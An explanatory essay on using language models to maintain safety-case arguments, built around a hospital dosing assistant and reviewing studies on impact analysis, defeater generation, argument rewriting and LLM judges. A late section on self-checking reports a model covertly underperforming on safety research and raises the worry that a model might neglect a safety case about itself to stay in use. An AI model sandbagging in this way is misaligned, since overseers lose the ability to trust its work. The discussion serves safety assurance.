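When engineers can't yet make a reasoning step deductive, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side claim that reads "something missing here" and leaving it unsupported, so that work can continue while the gap stays visible. Isabelle/SACM has a similar label, "needsSupport", for claims that engineers haven't yet developed.

Both methods also let engineers label a claim as an assumption, which is convenient but risky. Assurance 2.0 lets a branch end in an assumption, so the structural check would accept an argument supported only by the assumption that the assistant rarely gives dangerous answers. The drifted water-tank theorem had the same fault.

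Suppose the hospital opens its dialysis unit before the pharmacists have tested enough questions about dialysis patients. An engineer could add the assumption that answers about these patients are as safe as other answers, and the argument would look complete. If the engineer records a gap instead, the top claim becomes unsupported, and the hospital has to block dialysis questions, run the missing tests, or have a named person accept the risk for a stated period. The contract should therefore treat changing a gap into an assumption as a change to the argument that needs approval, even if the wording stays the same.

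## Can AI be trusted to repair an assurance argument written in prose?

An edit contract protects the hospital's claims and definitions, but somebody still has to do the rest of the update. A language model given that work would have four tasks. The table shows one thing it would have to get right in each for version 1.1.

| Job | What the model would have to get right |
|---|---|
| Find the affected parts | The claim about the filter depends on how the assistant writes doses |
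| Propose doubts | The supplier may be wrong that only the phrasing has changed |
| Rewrite the argument | "Version 1" becomes "version 1.1", but "dosing questions" stays as it is |
| Judge the result | A test report on version 1 does not describe version 1.1 |

Researchers have tested language models on each of these jobs, or something close to it, but no published study appears to have tested whether AI can repair a safety case after a real model revision. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. The studies are more useful for showing what kinds of mistakes the models made and how hard it was to decide what counted as a right answer.

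### Finding the affected parts

In *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis*, Etezadi, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) tested a tool called ProReFiCIA on 192 requirements for a satellite data link, taken from a real industrial document. A requirement resembles a claim because it states what a system must do, but the test included no warrants or evidence, so the tool might do better or worse on a safety case.

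The test used eleven changes, such as dropping the option of a dual launch. The reference answers listed 33 requirements as affected. For each change, GPT-4o read the whole list of requirements, picked those it classified as affected, and rechecked the rest. It then ranked its choices, and a smaller model checked them. When there were more than five choices, the tool dropped those that were both in the bottom half of the ranking and rejected by the smaller model.

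| Stage | Affected requirements found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 23 of 33 | 9 |
| After the second look | 28 of 33 | 49 |
| After filtering | 28 of 33 | 30 |
| After filtering, with background knowledge | 30 of 33 | 35 |

Averaged over the eleven changes, ProReFiCIA found 85.7% of the affected requirements while flagging 3.0% of the full list for inspection. When given the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles about satellite concepts as background knowledge, it found 95.8% and flagged 3.4%.

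That knowledge helped because some dependencies do not show in the wording. One change cited a guideline on electromagnetic compatibility, which is about keeping electronic equipment working properly in its surroundings. The change affected requirements about conditions at the equipment's location, such as temperature and humidity. Those requirements did not mention the guideline, and GPT-4o missed them until it had a description of what the guideline covered. Many of the false alarms were requirements that shared words with a change but did not depend on it.

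The hospital's filter would be a hard case for the same reason. Without information about how the filter reads doses, a model would have no basis for connecting it with a change of phrasing. That information is in the filter's code, so an encyclopedia would not help. Etezadi and colleagues report that two of the requirements the tool still missed needed this kind of technical knowledge of the system.

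The averages also understate how serious the misses are. The five requirements missed without background knowledge could have left up to five of the eleven analyses incomplete, and one missed claim is enough to make a safety case unsound.

### Proposing doubts and grading them

A language model can list many possible defeaters in seconds, but deciding which are good is harder. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) worked with 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had proposed in an earlier study. The defeaters concerned two real safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. One defeater pointed out that the collider's argument relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect beam loss, so a fault in that system could go unnoticed.

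Two reviewers had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. The usual measure of agreement between reviewers is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the reviewers agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each reviewer used each score. The reviewers agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%, on why the flaws in the cruise control case mattered. They would have agreed on about 57% by chance, so kappa was slightly below zero. The highest kappa on any part of either case was 0.44, which is moderate agreement.

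The reviewers gave the top score to about 70% of GPT-4's reasons for doubt, but they didn't agree on which ones deserved it, so the study has no solid reference answers for measuring a model.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a small classifier to do the grading, built on an older language model called BERT. Its reported average F1 score of 0.84 is too generous (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). They tested the classifier mainly on defeaters that the two reviewers had graded differently, and the score appears to count a grade as correct if it matches either reviewer's. When one reviewer has given a 1 and the other a 2, almost any grade will match one of them. Against each reviewer separately, the classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69. It also gave the top grade to 40 of 42 reasons in the cruise control case, where the reviewers had given it to 27 and 22. A grader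 that approves nearly everything would not help the hospital decide which doubts to investigate.

Robin Bloomfield, one of the developers of Assurance 2.0, tried a less formal experiment, described in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025). ChatGPT and Gemini each proposed defeaters for a report on an engineering project called HARDENS. Both lists covered the main risks, such as unsound tools and incomplete requirements, and each had useful items that the other lacked. Neither contained the doubt that Bloomfield considered most important, though both included the general class it belonged to. Similarly, a list given to a pharmacist might include "the test questions may be unrepresentative" without mentioning dialysis.

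The hospital needs a record of what happened to each doubt a model proposes. *Defeater Cards* lists 16 things to document, drawn from 46 papers. They include the system version in which the doubt was found, the background of the person or tool that raised it, and the events that should prompt another review. The card also keeps the arguments for doubts that reviewers rejected. If the hospital later learned that a certain model was unreliable on children's doses, it could look up every doubt it had dismissed on that model's advice. The format has been tried in two case studies, but no user study has yet measured whether it improves maintenance.

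### Rewriting the argument

Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, had an AI agent write 70 assurance cases about the cybersecurity of a wildfire monitoring system. The agent used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model small enough to run on the company's own computers. It searched the product's documents, refined its searches, and arranged what it found into claims, arguments and evidence. The agent wrote each case from scratch, so it did not have to preserve anything from an earlier version.

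In the finished cases, 307 of the 356 pieces of evidence (86%) cited a source document. Ikhwantri and colleagues say this measures whether readers can trace the evidence, not whether it is correct. They treat the other 49 as a useful sign of gaps in the company's documentation, which is fair because missing references are easy to see, but wrong ones are much harder to spot. If a model cited the pharmacists' report on version 1 under a claim about version 1.1, the evidence would still count as properly sourced.

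The researchers also trained a second model to judge whether one statement in a case supports another. It was right 88% of the time on an independent auditor's records, but the test contained at most 30 pairs of statements, all about the same product.

An update also has to preserve the meaning of most claims, and Bloomfield's slides include a rough measure of how well a model does this. Gemini Pro converted 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical form with a subject, a verb and an object, then turned each one back into English. Of these, 101 came back the same, 148 had small differences that did not affect the meaning, and 36 (13%) had lost or changed their meaning. At that rate, about five claims in a 40-claim safety case would lose or change their meaning.

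The losses were mostly qualifiers. For example, "internal and external non-nominal conditions" became "non-nominal conditions". Shortening "dosing questions" to "questions" is the same kind of error, and it would have made the hospital's limit ten times looser. The losses were partly due to the logical form, which had no room for qualifiers, so a model that edited the prose directly might keep more of them.

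Translating a claim back into English is also an incomplete check. Bloomfield gives the example "threat assessment by system architecture", which has no verb. If the model wrongly supplied "is adequate" when the author meant "is performed", the English version would repeat the mistake, so the two translations would match. A person would have to check the original to find the error.

AI may also structure arguments differently from people. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) shows an AI-written case whose claims and evidence connect in a different pattern from those in the human version. The AI's pattern isn't necessarily worse, but engineers trace later changes along those connections, so a model that rearranged them during an update could make the next update harder to trace.

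### Judging the result

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four assurance cases that people had drawn in GSN. The models assessed whether the links between claims and evidence were clear, whether the diagram followed the rules, whether the wording was complete, and whether the argument was convincing. Each model reviewed every case on each of these four criteria five times with each of three styles of instruction, which produced 960 reviews.

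No public set of expert reviews exists to use as reference answers, so one of the researchers scored all 960 reviews from 1 (best) to 5, following guidelines agreed with a colleague. DeepSeek-R1 got the best average, 1.95, when its instructions included steps to follow and an example of a finished review. Without those, the four models' averages ranged from 2.9 to 3.6.

The average of 1.95 combines three quite different scores. DeepSeek-R1's reviews scored about 1.2 for informativeness, 1.9 for avoiding false statements, and 2.7, the worst of the three, for usefulness to the people who maintain the case. The reviews were detailed and specific, but a fair amount of the detail was no help. For example, the models often reported documents as missing when the documents existed but nobody had supplied them.

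Some of the errors were basic. The safety case for a painkiller pump contained the claim "overinfusion is mitigated" with no support. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini both found this gap, but Gemini also wrongly reported that the claim about underinfusion lacked support, apparently because the two claims had been given the same label by mistake. All four models sometimes missed unsupported claims, which an ordinary program can find every time by following the links in the diagram.

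The models also rated the quality of each case, but their ratings agreed with each other only about as often as they would by chance. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still necessary. They also cite *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, in which two NASA engineers, Graydon and Lehman (2025), critically reviewed earlier research and concluded that nobody could yet say whether language models can do this work.

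### Fluent text that hides a missing step

A language model can write a weak argument in the same confident prose as a strong one, whereas a weak argument written by a person often looks weak. For example, a model might update the hospital's safety case to say: "Version 1.1 changes only the phrasing of doses. The test results for version 1 therefore remain valid."

Only the supplier's note supports the first sentence, and the "therefore" holds only if the filter can read the new phrasing, which the argument doesn't show. A busy reviewer could easily accept the argument anyway. The kernel would reject a formal proof with such a step missing. A false success in a formal proof also leaves an unauthorised change that software can detect, but here the model may have edited only the text it was told to edit, so there may be no such change to find.

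Barrett and colleagues use the term "pathological coherence" for an argument that holds together because its authors left out whatever did not fit. To detect it, they suggest asking, for example, whether awkward facts have been excluded, or whether the argument makes sense only because somebody narrowed the definition of the system. For the hospital, the second question would be whether "the assistant" still includes the filter.

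The hospital could also require the model to write each warrant as a separate claim, because an assumption is much easier to notice when it is stated than when it is only implied by a "therefore". For example, a pharmacist could discover with a single test that the claim "The new phrasing does not affect the filter" is false.

### When the author and the reviewer make the same mistakes

One safeguard is to have a second model check the first one's work. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. Suppose the first model leaves a serious flaw in 10 of every 100 updates, and the second misses 20% of flaws. If the second model is equally likely to miss any kind of flaw, 2 flawed updates in 100 get through, but as many as 10 could if it has the same blind spots as the first.

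Bloomfield's experiment with ChatGPT and Gemini shows how shared blind spots can also distort an estimate of what both models have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them, releasing them and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. The same formula works for two lists of doubts:

estimated total = (length of list 1 × length of list 2) / number on both lists

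If two models each list 20 doubts and 10 of them are on both lists, the estimated total is 40. The two lists contain 30 different doubts, so about 10 remain to be found. But the formula is reliable only if the lists are independent. Models trained on much of the same text will tend to list the same doubts, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If only 5 of the 10 shared doubts would have appeared on both lists by chance, the true total would be nearer 80. Bloomfield got estimates of about 30 for the leading doubts and 70 for the longer lists, but presents them as speculation, partly for this reason.

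Using models from different companies should help a little, since ChatGPT and Gemini found different things. People can provide more independence, but they lose some of it if they read the model's list first, so the pharmacists would do better to write down their own doubts before reading it.

### Approving what nobody understands

Until recently, a good safety case was evidence that somebody understood the system, because nobody could have written one otherwise. British nuclear regulators treat safety cases partly as a way for companies to demonstrate that understanding. Bloomfield distinguishes the effort that makes engineers understand a system from the effort of handling long and complicated documents. AI could usefully remove the second kind, but it may also remove the first, and the finished document would look the same either way.

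Bloomfield found using AI to search for defeaters "somewhat addictive" and warns that it can replace actual thinking. Long lists of defeaters can also obscure the few that matter. Yu and colleagues mention the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly.

At the hospital, this could happen gradually. A tool like ProReFiCIA might flag six parts of the safety case after each update, and a pharmacist would inspect those six. If nothing goes wrong for a year, the pharmacist has less and less reason to read the rest. If the tool then misses an affected part, nobody may know the argument well enough to notice.

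Dykstra recommends that assurance arguments for AI agents record what authority people have delegated, which evidence AI produced, and what remains unknown. An outsider could then see how much of the hospital's safety case a person had examined, but the record wouldn't make anyone understand the case.

### A model that checks itself

ProReFiCIA provides some evidence that self-checking can correct a model's inattention but is much less useful when the model lacks the necessary knowledge. The same model chose the requirements, looked again and ranked its own choices. The second look recovered 5 of the 10 affected requirements that GPT-4o had missed at first, probably because the list was shorter and models tend to overlook items in the middle of a long one. Asking again did not recover the other five, which needed knowledge that GPT-4o was not using.

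The risk is greater when a model maintains a safety case about itself or a closely related model. The hospital's assistant and its maintenance tool might both run on the same supplier's model. The tool would then probably accept the same doses as the assistant, so it would be least likely to catch the mistakes most typical of the assistant.

A model might also put less effort into the work than it could. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. That research was not about maintaining safety cases, and nobody has shown that a model would neglect a safety case about itself. But the finding makes it harder to defend self-assessment by testing the model on practice repairs first, because a model that does good work on those might not do so on a repair that affects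 whether it stays in use.

The hospital can reduce these risks by using another company's model for maintenance and leaving the final decision to a person. That person's approval helps only if they understand what the model has done.

### Testing the person who decides

Barrett and colleagues propose making decision-makers show that they understand a safety case before they act on it. Along with the case, the decision-maker would produce a "personal understanding statement". This is a small assurance argument of its own, whose main claim is that the person understands enough to make the decision. The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be making. For each of these, the person has to demonstrate five abilities. Applied to the hospital's safety argument, the tests might look like this:

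| Ability | What the decision-maker would have to do |
|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how 2,995 clean answers support a limit of 1 in 1,000 |
| Explain | Describe to a ward manager, without notes from an AI, what the filter does for the argument |
| Predict | Say which claims would fail if the assistant could write prescriptions |
| Challenge | Find the flaw in a plausible update written by an AI |
| Revise | Say how the claim would have to change if the test produced one dangerous answer |

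The prediction test would have been especially useful for version 1.1. Anyone who could predict how the filter would behave if the assistant wrote doses differently would have caught the problem with the 250 mg tablets. Barrett and colleagues also suspect that prediction will be a particularly important ability.

The flawed update in the fourth row directly tests for automation bias, because someone who approves everything will always fail it. The hospital would learn little from a single planted flaw, since a reviewer who catches only half of all flaws would pass half the time. With five flaws, the same reviewer would catch them all only about 3% of the time.

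Nobody can understand every part of a large safety case, so the statement lets people rely on colleagues, provided they say where they are doing so and why they trust those colleagues. They also list what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. A hospital director need not know how the filter's code works, but does need to know that the filter expects a single number of milligrams. A director who did not understand this could learn it, rely on a named person who does, or postpone the decision.

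There is no evidence that people who pass the tests make better decisions, because nobody took the tests that the team wrote for all five abilities in the RobotCorp exercise. Writing the statements did make team members admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had built the safety case themselves. Barrett and colleagues also leave open how the method would work in a large company, where the chief executive relies on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. The tests would also take time, and an organisation in a hurry might turn them into another form to fill in, perhaps with an AI's help.

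### Why use AI anyway?

If AI doesn't repair the argument, a careful expert with plenty of time rarely will. The 2016 survey of safety practitioners found that people often trace changes to safety cases by hand and without the links they need. Yu and colleagues mention that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers of a safety case that long may check its presentation but not its argument. Human judgement is not a very firm standard either, as the two reviewers of GPT-4's defeaters showed.

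Speed matters more for AI systems than it did for aircraft or railways. Dykstra warns that AI systems may change too quickly for people to update an assurance case by hand. If a supplier updates a hospital's model every month and a manual review takes six weeks, the argument will always describe a system the hospital no longer uses. An imperfect analysis on the day of the update might prevent more harm than a better one finished too late.

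AI can also screen large numbers of requirements for an engineer to review. Checking all 192 satellite requirements against each of the eleven changes would have taken 2,112 separate judgements. ProReFiCIA reduced this to 58 but missed five affected requirements. When Etezadi and colleagues had GPT-4o consider each requirement on its own, it found all 33 affected requirements but also raised 252 false alarms. An engineer would have had to inspect 285 items, about five times as many as with the full tool but only about an eighth of the total. The researchers preferred the shorter list, but the longer one may well be better for a safety case, where one miss can leave a dangerous claim in place.

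This argument is strongest when the AI can only add to the work that people have decided to do. If the pharmacists trace a change themselves and a model suggests three more claims to check, the suggestions may prevent an overdose, and checking a bad one takes only a few minutes. Letting the model clear claims as unaffected could do far more damage, because a mistake would remove a check that a person would otherwise have made. The scheme in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* would go further and let software maintain low-impact claims. That would save more time, but it depends on knowing in advance which claims are low-impact. Before version 1.1, the hospital would probably have mistakenly classed a note about how the assistant phrased its doses as low-impact.
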